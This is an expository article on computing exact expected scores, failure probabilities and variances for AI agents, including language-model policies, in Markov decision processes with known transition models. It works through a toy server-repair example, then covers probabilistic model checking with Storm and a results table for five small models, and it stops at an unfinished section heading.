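# Evaluating AI agents by planning in environments with known transition models

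## The agent, the environment and the Markov property

An AI agent is a program that acts on an environment step by step and receives the results of its actions. The environment may be a board game, a simulated building or a computer's file system. Evaluators usually measure an agent by running it on a task many times and averaging the scores. An evaluator who knows exactly how the environment responds to each action can instead calculate the average that an endless series of runs would approach, the probability that the agent fails, and the best average that any agent could reach. These calculations use planning algorithms, which researchers first developed to choose good courses of action. The agent being tested can be any program that picks actions, and is now often a language model.

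The mathematics dates from the 1950s. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied when to inspect, repair or replace the parts of a machine. He expressed the cost of producing N items in terms of the cost of producing N − 1, a technique called dynamic programming. Ronald Howard published a second standard algorithm, policy iteration, in a 1960 book. It grew out of work on catalogue mailings for the retailer Sears. Howard (2002) recalled a model with about 50 states whose best policy was expected to add several million dollars a year in profit.

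### The repair sandbox

The repair sandbox is a toy example in which an agent has three moves to repair a broken server configuration. At each move it chooses either a careful fix or a forced fix. A careful fix works with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the configuration broken. A forced fix works with probability 0.8 and otherwise destroys the data. The episode ends early if the configuration is repaired or the data is destroyed. The score is 1 if the configuration is repaired and 0 otherwise.

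A *state* is the evaluator's description of the environment at one moment. In the sandbox, the evaluator records the condition of the configuration and, while it is broken, the number of moves left. This gives six states: repaired, destroyed, and broken with three, two, one or no moves left. The *transition model* lists the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. For the sandbox, it fits in a small table.

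| State | After a careful fix | After a forced fix |
|---|---|---|
| Broken, 3 moves left | Repaired 0.5; broken with 2 left 0.5 | Repaired 0.8; destroyed 0.2 |
| Broken, 2 moves left | Repaired 0.5; broken with 1 left 0.5 | Repaired 0.8; destroyed 0.2 |
| Broken, 1 move left | Repaired 0.5; broken with 0 left 0.5 | Repaired 0.8; destroyed 0.2 |

The remaining three states are final. A *reward* is a number that the evaluator attaches to each step, and the score of a run is the sum of its rewards. In the sandbox, the reward is 1 for the step that repairs the configuration and 0 for every other step. An agent that runs out of moves therefore scores 0, the same as an agent that destroys the data. Most server owners would rank those two outcomes differently, so an evaluator may want to report the probability of destruction separately, alongside the expected score.

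An *episode* is one run of the task from its starting state to its end, and a *rollout* is a complete run of the agent through an episode. The *horizon* is the largest number of actions that an episode allows, which is three here. For tasks with no natural end, evaluators often multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less. The choice of horizon and discount factor can change which actions count as mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, shows a small environment in which the agent picks one of three paths at the start. Over a horizon of five steps, the first path is best, with a total of 6 against 0 for each of the others. In the same environment with no horizon and a discount factor of 0.9, the second path is best, with 59.0 against 16.2 for the first and 58.5 for the third.

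A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its actions. Always forcing is a policy; so is tossing a coin at every move. The *value* of a policy is the expected total reward from a given point onward if the agent follows it. In symbols, for a policy π and a starting state s,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and γ is 1 in a short task like the sandbox. An agent that forces at its first move has a value of 0.8, since everything hangs on that one action. The *optimal value* is the highest value that any policy can reach from the same point. For less obvious policies the evaluator needs the Bellman equations, which tie the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it.

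### The Markov property

An environment has the *Markov property* if the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the environment reached that state. In the sandbox, for example, a careful fix works with probability 0.5 whether it is the agent's first attempt or its third. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, a transition model and rewards that together have this property.

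Whether the Markov property holds depends largely on what the evaluator includes in the state. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model steer through small mazes, some of which contained a key and a locked door. The door blocks an agent without the key. A state that records only the agent's cell therefore lacks the Markov property, because the same step from the same cell sometimes leads through the doorway and sometimes leaves the agent where it is. Adding whether the agent carries the key fixes this. Similarly, the chance that Bellman's machine breaks down depends on wear, so Bellman defined the state as a list of counts. Each count is the number of items produced since someone last examined one possible source of failure. Together, the counts contain everything about the machine's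 past that affects its future.

The *history* is everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. A *memoryless policy* has action probabilities that depend only on the current state, while a *history-dependent policy* may act differently in the same state after different histories. For example, suppose a person has a broken configuration and one move left. They are following a history-dependent policy if they force the fix because two careful attempts have just failed, but would have been patient if someone else had reported the same configuration with one move left.

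Histories matter most obviously when the agent cannot see the whole state. Under *partial observation*, it receives only an observation, which depends on the state but may be incomplete or wrong. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot travelling from an office to a printer that may end up in either of two places that both look like a hall but require different moves. If the robot always responds to the same appearance with the same move, its expected number of steps is infinite. Remembering earlier observations can help it tell the two places apart. The formal treatment replaces the unseen state with a belief state, the probability of each possible state given the history.

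The evaluator can know the full state of the environment even when the agent can't see it. In one version of the maze built by Arghal and colleagues, fog covers every cell that the agent has not yet come close enough to see, but the experimenters still know where the walls and the goal are. An evaluator can therefore compare the agent's score with the best possible score for an agent that sees everything, or with the best possible score for an agent that sees only what this one saw. An agent with a limited view often can't reach the first score, however well it acts.

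### How a language model becomes a policy

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function from a text prompt to a probability distribution over possible text replies, from which the system then draws one. To turn this into a policy, a developer needs code that writes the state or observation as a prompt and a parser that extracts an action from the reply.

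Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, write the whole arrangement as

$$\pi(s) = O\big(f(I(s))\big),$$

where I turns the state s into a prompt, f is the language model and O is the parser. One of their tasks is Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid of ice with holes in it. The prompt explains the layout and the risk of slipping, gives the agent's current position as a number from 0 to 15, and requests a single word: left, down, right or up. If the reply names no valid action, the parser either falls back on a preset action or raises an error.

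The evaluation tests all three parts of the formula together. A better prompt or a more lenient parser changes the policy, even if the model stays the same. In the taxi task from the same work, the state includes the passenger's location and destination, but the prompt gives only the taxi's coordinates and remaining fuel. However capable the model is, this agent must treat two states the same way when they differ only in the passenger's location or destination.

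Gross and colleagues send a fresh prompt for every state and include nothing about earlier moves. Arghal and colleagues do the same in their fully visible mazes, where the model receives the current grid and returns a small structured answer containing one of four directions. Gross and colleagues justify the design by the Markov property, which makes memoryless policies sufficient. They are right about the best policy, since an agent in an MDP gains nothing by remembering how it reached a state. But their agent is memoryless because they built the prompt that way, not because the Markov property guarantees it.

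Most agents in ordinary use work differently. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The model receives the instructions and the user's request, and either answers or requests a tool call, such as a shell command. Codex runs the command, appends the call, its result and a record of the model's reasoning to the prompt, and queries the model again. Each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, partly so that the system can reuse earlier computation. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the text grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation, including an encrypted item that outsiders cannot read.

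For an evaluator this changes the object of study. The prompt keeps growing, so the model practically never receives the same input twice within an episode, even when the environment returns to a state it has been in before. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of environments for such agents, accordingly define the policy as a function of the history from the start:

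$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

The agent samples its action at step t from a probability distribution that depends on the history so far, which consists of all observations, actions and rewards up to the latest observation. In practice, the transcript also contains the agent's own earlier remarks, which can affect its next action even though they didn't change the environment.

### Two meanings of a known model

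When people call an environment's model known, they may mean that they can look up its probabilities, or only that they have a program that simulates it. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the first kind of access descriptive and the second generative. With descriptive access, a query about a state and an action returns every possible next state with its probability. With generative access, it returns a single next state, drawn at random, without its probability.

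Exact evaluation requires the explicit model. In the sandbox, the table gives the chance that a forced fix works as 0.8, so there is nothing to estimate. With only a simulator of the sandbox, someone could try the forced fix 100 times and count the successes, but the resulting success rate would have a standard error of four percentage points, and that uncertainty would carry over into every figure calculated from it.

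Simulators also differ in where they let the evaluator start. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the least restrictive kind, which accepts any pair of state and action and returns an independent sample. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from a local simulator, which can return only to states that an earlier run has reached. A virtual machine with saved snapshots is roughly a local simulator. The most restrictive simulators can only run forward from the beginning or restart. If the agent is history-dependent, the evaluator also has to restore its transcript to continue the same run, because a snapshot of the machine restores only the environment.

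Grid worlds are the standard case of an explicit model. The mazes of Arghal and colleagues have deterministic moves, and Gross and colleagues specify Frozen Lake in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems so that software can analyse them. Many board games also qualify. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) presents a library of games in which chance is an extra player with a fixed, known policy. Backgammon has this player, but chess and Go don't. One function in the library returns every outcome of a chance event with its probability. In the documentation's example, a miniature card game called Leduc poker, the first private card has six outcomes with probability 1/6 each, and the next has five with probability 1/5 each. Such a program is as good as a table of transition probabilities, since an evaluator can follow every branch instead of sampling one. The library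 only partly supports games whose code makes random draws internally, and those games are simulators unless someone rewrites them to list the outcomes and their probabilities.

In the board games, an opponent fits into the transition model only if the evaluator knows the opponent's policy and that policy stays fixed. Otherwise the problem is a game in the technical sense, and the best score depends on what the opponent does. A board game can also have too many states to list, even when its rules are fully explicit. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states by Kaelbling and colleagues' count, compared with 16 cells in Frozen Lake.

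Most benchmarks for language-model agents supply simulators. Li and colleagues contrast older simulators, whose states and transition rules are defined in advance, with environments where the agent writes free text, calls tools and receives web pages or the output of code. An evaluator can run such an environment and often copy it. In principle the code determines everything that happens, but the state consists of every file and running process, and nobody has a usable list of those. Benchmark code sometimes amounts to an explicit model, for instance when a small program simulates a shop or booking system with a handful of variables and its author has written each random event as a list of outcomes. Moerland and colleagues say that descriptive models are typically the hardest kind to obtain.

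### Where history enters

In the current sandbox, only two failed careful fixes lead to the state "broken, one move left", so two histories that end there can differ only in the text the agent has written along the way. Suppose the agent also has a third action, reading the log, which uses a move and leaves the configuration unchanged. The same state can then follow two failed fixes, two readings of the log, or one of each, and history can make a difference in three places.

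The agent's policy can depend on history. In the same environment state, a language model may try the forced fix if its transcript contains two failures, and the careful fix if it contains two log readings. The transition model is still correct and the optimal value is unchanged, but a single set of action probabilities for each state no longer describes the agent. The evaluator has to either add to the state whatever part of the transcript affects the agent's choice, or estimate the agent's performance by running it through whole histories.

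The Markov property can fail because of the environment. Suppose a careful fix never works on half of all broken configurations and always works on the other half. The first attempt still works with probability 0.5. After one failure, every later attempt will fail, but after two readings of an uninformative log, the chance of success is still 0.5. No single entry in the table can be right for both runs, and a planner that uses 0.5 throughout will get even the optimal value wrong. Recording the earlier failure in the state solves this problem. When the hidden facts are less clear-cut, the planner can use belief states instead.

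The goal can also introduce a dependence on history. The server's owner might award the point only if the agent read the log before repairing anything. The transitions are still Markov, but the same successful repair can earn 1 in one run and 0 in another because the recorded state doesn't include whether the agent read the log. Adding a yes-or-no entry for this makes the reward depend on the state rather than the history.

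These remedies are not interchangeable. The entry about the log makes it possible to compute the owner's rule and the best score under it. But a language model that rereads its entire transcript may still act differently in two runs with identical states, including that entry.

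## Computing an agent's expected score exactly

To compute a memoryless agent's expected score, an evaluator needs the transition model, the rewards and the agent's action probabilities in each state. The calculation starts at the end of the task, where no rewards remain, and works back to the beginning.

### Working backwards from the last move

For a given policy π, the Bellman equation is known as the *Bellman expectation equation*:

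$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the transition model's probability that this action leads to state s′, and r is the reward for the step. The value of s is the probability-weighted average, over all possible actions and next states, of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The equation depends on the Markov property because V(s′) must be the same however the agent reached s′.

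An agent that flips a fair coin between the two fixes at every move in the repair sandbox has a value of 0 when no moves are left. With one move left, its chance of a repair is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. With two moves left, it has the same 0.65 chance of an immediate repair, plus a 0.25 chance of trying a careful fix that fails, which leaves it with one move and a value of 0.65. Its value with two moves left is therefore 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.8125. The same calculation with three moves left gives 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.8125 = 0.853125, the agent's value for the whole task.

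This procedure is *backward induction*. The number of possible runs can grow exponentially with the number of moves, but the work of backward induction grows only linearly. It requires an order in which each state is evaluated after all the states that can follow it. The sandbox has such an order because each state includes the number of moves left, but a grid world doesn't, because the agent can return to the same cell. For tasks like this with a fixed horizon, Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses a separate copy of the state set for each step, which is equivalent to adding the number of remaining steps to the state.

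### The best and worst possible scores

To find the optimal value, the evaluator replaces the average over the agent's choices with a maximum. The result is the *optimality equation*:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{*}(s')\big].$$

With one move left in the sandbox, a forced fix has an expected score of 0.80 and a careful fix 0.50. With two moves left, a careful fix is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90, compared with 0.80 for a forced fix. With three left, a careful fix is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.95. The best plan is to try a careful fix on the first two moves and a forced fix on the third, because a failed forced fix rules out further attempts, and none remain after the third move.

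Grand-Clément proves that in an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a single deterministic, memoryless policy achieves the optimal value from every state, and no history-dependent policy does better. Therefore, no agent in the sandbox can have an expected score above 0.95, even a language model that rereads a long transcript.

Taking a minimum instead of a maximum gives the worst possible score. With one move left, the worst choice is the careful fix, and with three it is the forced fix.

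| Moves left | Best value | Coin-flipper's value | Worst value | Coin-flipper's probability of destroying the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.8125 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.853125 | 0.80 | 0.13125 |

### Reading an exact score

A score of 0.853125 looks close to the best possible 0.95, but no agent can score below 0.80. On a scale from worst to best, the coin-flipper is at

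$$\frac{0.853125 - 0.80}{0.95 - 0.80} \approx 0.35,$$

or about 35% of the way up. The range can be surprisingly narrow in larger tasks too. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, analyse Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. They use Storm, a program that computes probabilities and expected rewards from an explicit model. Whatever the players do, a game lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, so averages of 21 and 22 rounds are near opposite ends of what is possible.

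Another common zero point is an agent that acts at random. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) scores agents in small grid worlds by

$$\frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{optimal}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

By this measure, the coin-flipper scores 0, an agent that is always careful scores 0.23, and one that always forces scores −0.55. In that work, both reference scores are averages over 2,000 sampled episodes, so noise can push a near-optimal agent slightly above 1. If the evaluator computes the agent's score and both reference scores exactly, no agent can score above 1.

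I would be wary of averaging such normalised scores over many tasks without also looking at the raw ones.

 A task where the choice of action hardly matters then counts as much as one where it decides everything.

The share of states in which an agent picks an optimal action is a poor substitute for its score. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), language models wrote small neural networks to serve as policies. Networks that chose an optimal action in only 39% of states still reached the optimal probability of success, because they made their errors in states that did not affect the result.

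An exact score also depends on what the evaluator decided to measure. Compare an agent that is always careful with one that always forces:

- **Horizon.** The forcing agent scores 0.80 however many moves it has. The careful agent scores 0.50 with one move, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three, so it overtakes only at the third.
- **Discount.** With three moves and a discount factor of 0.8, the careful agent's value falls to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.78, and the forcing agent is ahead again.
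- **Reward.** If destroying the data costs 2 points, the plan careful, careful, forced earns 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.85. The always-careful agent never destroys anything and keeps its 0.875. The order of these two changes once the penalty exceeds 1.5 points.

Orchard shows the same dependence on the goal. The policy that Storm found for winning the game has a 0.77 probability of collecting all the cherries before the raven arrives, compared with 0.91 for a policy chosen for that goal.

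### Failure probabilities and variance

To compute the probability of a failure, the evaluator assigns a reward of 1 to that failure and 0 to everything else, then runs the same recursion without discounting. The coin-flipper destroys the data on its last move with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. With two moves left, the probability is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.125, and with three it is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.13125. The probability that the agent tries three careful fixes, all of them fail, and the configuration stays broken is 0.015625.

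The variance of the score takes one more recursion. Let M(s) be the expected square of the total reward from state s onward. Squaring "reward now plus discounted reward later" and averaging gives

$$M(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r^2 + 2\gamma r V^{\pi}(s') + \gamma^2 M(s')\big],$$

and the variance is M(s) − V(s)². Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, credit equations of this kind to Matthew Sobel's work of 1982 on discounted tasks and extend them to tasks that end. The equations for V and M are linear, so they are no harder to solve than the Bellman equation.

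In the sandbox every score is 0 or 1, so M equals V and the coin-flipper's variance is 0.853 × 0.147 ≈ 0.125. An evaluator can use this variance to estimate how many rollouts the exact calculation saves. The always-careful agent beats the coin-flipper by about 0.022, and an evaluator would need roughly 2,000 rollouts of each agent before that gap was twice its standard error.

*Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives a recursion for the variance itself when rewards depend only on the state and action. The variance from a given point is γ² times the sum of the variance of the next state's value and the expected variance from the next state onward. The evaluator can use this recursion to see which steps contribute most of the variance.

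### Tasks that can return to the same state

If the sandbox has no limit on moves, a failed careful fix leads back to the same broken state, and backward induction has no last move to start from. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coin-flipper's value v satisfies v = 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.25v, so v = 0.65/0.775 ≈ 0.839.

With many states there is one such equation for each, and the evaluator solves them together:

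$$(I - \gamma P_{\pi})\,v = r_{\pi}.$$

The matrix $P_\pi$ describes the *induced Markov chain*, giving the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the policy. The vector $r_\pi$ lists the expected one-step reward from each state, $v$ lists the values, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The system has exactly one solution if the discount factor is below 1. Without discounting, it still has a unique solution over the non-final states if the agent is certain to reach a final state eventually.

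The optimality equation contains a maximum, so it isn't linear. *Value iteration* solves it by repeated approximation. The evaluator starts with a guess, such as 0 for every state, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, and uses the result as the next guess. In the unlimited sandbox with γ = 0.9, successive sweeps give 0.80, 0.86, 0.887 and 0.899, approaching the true value of 0.909 for an agent that is always careful. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

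The evaluator uses the largest change in value between successive sweeps to decide when to stop. Kaelbling and colleagues report that if this change is below ε, the policy that acts greedily on the current values is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of optimal in every state. The error in the computed values is at most half of that. To guarantee a policy within 0.01 of optimal in the unlimited sandbox, the largest change must fall below about 0.00056, which happens on the eighth sweep, although the greedy policy is already optimal after the first.

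The guarantee disappears when γ = 1, which is common when computing probabilities of success or failure. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) give an example in which the evaluator stops once the change falls below 0.05. It stops on the fourth sweep with a computed probability of 0.42, but the true probability is 0.5. Volk and colleagues produced a similar error on Orchard by loosening Storm's precision setting from 0.000001 to 0.1, which gave a maximum probability of winning of 0.58 instead of 0.63.

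One remedy, interval iteration, runs a second sequence that starts too high and comes down, and stops when the two sequences are close. Hartmanns and Kaminski propose a method that needs less computation. It runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and applies further sweeps to the guess. If all the values go down, the guess was an upper bound. If not, the method resumes value iteration from below with a stricter threshold and then makes a new guess.

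### Where the number of states stops the calculation

According to *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), solving the linear system for N states and M actions takes about N³ arithmetic steps, and one sweep of value iteration takes about MN². Backward induction over H moves takes at most H such sweeps. These figures assume that any state can follow any other. Usually each action leads to only a few states, so a sweep takes about MN steps. The full Orchard game has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. One sweep goes through each transition once, whereas solving the linear system without taking advantage of the zeros in its matrix would take about 10¹³ steps.

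Value iteration needs more sweeps as the discount factor approaches 1. Littman and colleagues construct a task with three states in which the agent takes either a single large penalty or a penalty of 1 per step forever. The single penalty is slightly smaller than the discounted total of the recurring ones, but value iteration starting from zero counts only one more step of the recurring penalty with each sweep. It therefore selects the wrong action for about 22 sweeps when γ = 0.9 and about 458 when γ = 0.99. *Policy iteration* avoids this slow convergence by solving the linear system for one policy, switching to any action that looks better, and repeating. *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2017) cites a 2011 proof by Yinyu Ye that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of repetitions grows only polynomially with the numbers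 of states and actions.

The main obstacle is N, the number of states. An environment described by forty yes-or-no facts has about 10¹² possible states. Backgammon has 10²⁰, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take 800 million terabytes. An evaluator can leave out states that no run from the start can reach, and can sometimes merge states that behave alike. Volk and colleagues shrank the Orchard model by 95% through merging. Merging preserves the best and worst possible scores, but it preserves a particular agent's score only if the agent also acts alike in the merged states. A language model may act differently in those states if their prompts are worded differently.

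### What the evaluator must know about the agent

The evaluator needs both the transition model and the agent's action probabilities in every state the agent can reach, including those it rarely reaches. For a language model, there are three ways to get these probabilities.

The most direct way to find the probability of each action is to read the model's token probabilities, where a token is a word or piece of a word. If the reply is a single word, the evaluator adds up the probabilities of all replies that the parser turns into the same action, using the agent's sampling settings. This stops being practical when the model reasons in text before it answers, because the probability of an action is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it.

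Even token probabilities can change when the same prompt is rerun. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times on open models, alongside varying other prompts. Most probabilities barely changed, but those between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. This happens because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, which changes with the other work on the chip. The variation is largest when several tokens have similar probabilities, so it matters most when an agent has no clear preference between actions.

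A second way is to fix the random seed, or to set the temperature to zero so the model always takes the most probable token. In principle the agent then has one action per state, so one query per state is enough. But this evaluates a different policy from the one that samples at random. If a fixed seed determined the coin-flipper's three choices, the result would be one of eight equally likely policies. Four of them score 0.80, two score 0.90, one scores 0.875 and one scores 0.95. Their average is 0.853125, which is not the score of any of the eight.

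These settings also don't guarantee the same reply every time. Willison (2025), a software developer, describes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that traces most of the variation in hosted models to server load. The load determines how many requests the server processes together (the batch size), which alters the rounding. The company also released code intended to make the results independent of batch size.

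The third way is to query the model repeatedly in each state and count its actions. This gives an estimate rather than an exact score, but often a better estimate than rollouts would give. With 100 queries in each of the sandbox's three broken states, the estimate of the coin-flipper's score has a standard error of about 0.005. The same 300 queries would be enough for about 229 rollouts, which would give a standard error of about 0.023. Querying each state gives a smaller error because the evaluator has to estimate only the agent's choices, and can use the transition model to account exactly for the randomness in whether fixes work.

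## Checking a language model's policy with a probabilistic model checker

Storm, the program that analysed Orchard, is a probabilistic model checker. The user specifies a property precisely, and Storm computes the probability that it holds. An evaluator can therefore ask many questions about an agent without writing a new recursion for each. Storm can read models written in the language of PRISM, another model checker.

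In October 2025, Gross and colleagues published a tool that lets Storm check a language model's choices. The user supplies an MDP in the PRISM language, a property, and the agent's policy, which consists of the prompt-writing code, the language model and the parser. The tool builds the induced Markov chain, and Storm checks the property on that chain.

### Writing down the environment and the question

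A PRISM model declares a few variables, and each state is a combination of their values. Commands describe the actions. Each command states when the action is available and lists its possible outcomes with their probabilities. The repair sandbox needs two variables: the condition of the configuration (0 for broken, 1 for repaired, 2 for destroyed) and the number of moves left. Two commands then cover everything that can happen:

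```
[careful] condition=0 & moves>0 -> 0.5 : (condition'=1) & (moves'=0)
                                 + 0.5 : (moves'=moves-1);
[forced]  condition=0 & moves>0 -> 0.8 : (condition'=1) & (moves'=0)
                                 + 0.2 : (condition'=2) & (moves'=0);
```

The prime marks a variable's value after the move. The commands set the remaining moves to 0 whenever the episode ends early, because otherwise a repair with two moves left and a repair with one left would count as different states.

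The user writes the property in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). A PCTL property combines a condition on runs with a bound on the probability that a run meets it. The simplest condition is "eventually", written F or ◇, which holds for a run if at least one of its states has the stated feature. For example,

$$P_{\le 0.1}(F\ \text{destroyed})$$

requires that the agent destroy the data with probability at most 0.1. The coin-flipping agent violates it, since its probability is 0.13125. Evaluators often leave out the bound and ask for the probability itself.

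The condition "φ until ψ" holds for a run if ψ becomes true at some point and φ is true in every state before that. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* gives an example with a taxi that has a ten-unit fuel tank. The taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, must never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel:

$$P_{\ge 1}\big(\neg(\text{passenger} \wedge \text{fuel} < 4)\ U\ \text{jobs done} = 2\big).$$

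If the taxi drops to three units with a passenger on board but still reaches the gas station and finishes both jobs, the run satisfies "eventually two jobs" but not the until condition. A model checker can compute an until probability by treating every forbidden state as final and calculating the probability of eventually reaching the goal. In the sandbox, destroying the data already ends the episode, so "not destroyed until repaired" is the same as "eventually repaired". Goals that depend on a longer sequence of past events need extra entries in the state, which an automaton can supply.

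The evaluator has to translate an informal requirement into one of these formulas, and language models can't yet be relied on to help. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### Building the chain one query at a time

The tool for language models extends *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier tool for neural networks. COOL-MC connects Storm to policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. It uses only the actions the policy chooses, not its internals. It begins at the starting state, gets an action from the policy, and looks up in the MDP which states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left, so the chain includes only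 actions the policy chooses.

A sandbox agent that uses force on its first move needs only one query, and its chain has three states: broken with three moves left, repaired, and destroyed. An agent that is always careful needs three queries, and its chain never includes the destroyed state.

Once the chain is complete, Storm assigns each state s a number x(s), the probability of eventually reaching a target state from there. Volk and colleagues describe how this works in the more general case where the choices are still open. For a finished chain, it comes down to

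$$x(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a target,} \\ 0 & \text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to a target,} \\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, x(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second line matters for agents that can loop. If an agent stays in the same cell forever, the third line reduces to x = x, which any number satisfies. A graph search finds these states before any equations are solved. Storm then solves the equations for the remaining states numerically, so an "exact" result in this literature may still contain a tiny rounding or convergence error.

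The chain can be far smaller than the MDP. In the 2022 experiments, the MDP for a taxi task had 8,576 states and the trained policy's chain had 252. For a stock-trading task, the figures were 14,760 and 130. The saving is smaller when the environment's randomness can take the agent to many states. On a 10 × 10 grid with two moving obstacles, the chain still had 1,000,000 of the original 1,077,628 states, but only about a quarter of the 119 million transitions, because the policy keeps one action out of four. This reduction let Storm check the chain, whereas it ran out of memory on the full MDP. On a 12 × 12 grid, checking the chain failed as well.

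*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to treatment policies in an MDP small enough to check in full. In larger environments, an evaluator may only be able to check the Markov chain that a particular policy induces.

According to *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), the induced chain captures all of a policy's observable behaviour: the states it visits, its transitions and the probabilities of all outcomes. Two agents with identical chains therefore get the same answer to every question about reaching a state, even if they would act differently in states that neither reaches.

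### Five small models on three tasks

Gross and colleagues tested five open models that can run on an ordinary computer, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. These models were small even by the standards of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The researchers fixed the random seeds so that each model would always give the same reply to the same prompt. For comparison, they trained a neural network for each task by reinforcement learning.

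Each task has one kind of failure. The taxi fails if it runs out of fuel, and it is instructed to avoid this by reaching the gas station. In Frozen Lake, the agent starts in one corner of a 4 × 4 grid and tries to reach a frisbee in the opposite corner. It fails if it falls into one of four holes. It moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. In Stock Market, the agent buys, sells or holds while prices change at random, and it fails if it has neither money nor stocks left. The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of states in the chain in brackets.

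| Agent | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: in the water | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | timed out |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel in the taxi task. Each language model's chain for this task has as many transitions as states, so every state has a single successor. The chains therefore contain no randomness, and all the language models' results are 0 or 1. An evaluator could have got the same results from one rollout per model, stopping when the taxi ran out of fuel or returned to an earlier state.

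The two models with a perfect score didn't do the taxi's usual job either. *Weight-Space Programming* notes that a single job from the starting position uses the full tank of ten units, so a chain with 6 or 11 states is too short to contain two completed jobs. The reinforcement-learning policy from 2022, whose chain also has 252 states, completes two jobs with probability 1. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models because their prompt didn't mention passengers.

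On Frozen Lake, four of the models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98. Solving the Bellman expectation equation for this grid gives a probability of 0.986 for an agent that picks its directions at random. The four models therefore did barely better than chance, even though the prompt gave the holes' locations.

Most of the computing time went on querying the models. DeepSeek-R1 was the smallest of the five but took by far the longest, probably because it reasons at length before it answers. It needed 15,276 seconds (over four hours) for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. The other four models took between half a second and 14 seconds for the whole task. In Stock Market, DeepSeek-R1 reached the five-hour limit before its chain was complete. The published table lists its bankruptcy probability as 0, but this is not a result because the chain was incomplete.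 Llama's chain of 691 states took 678 seconds, about a second per state.

### Why Mistral never fell into the water

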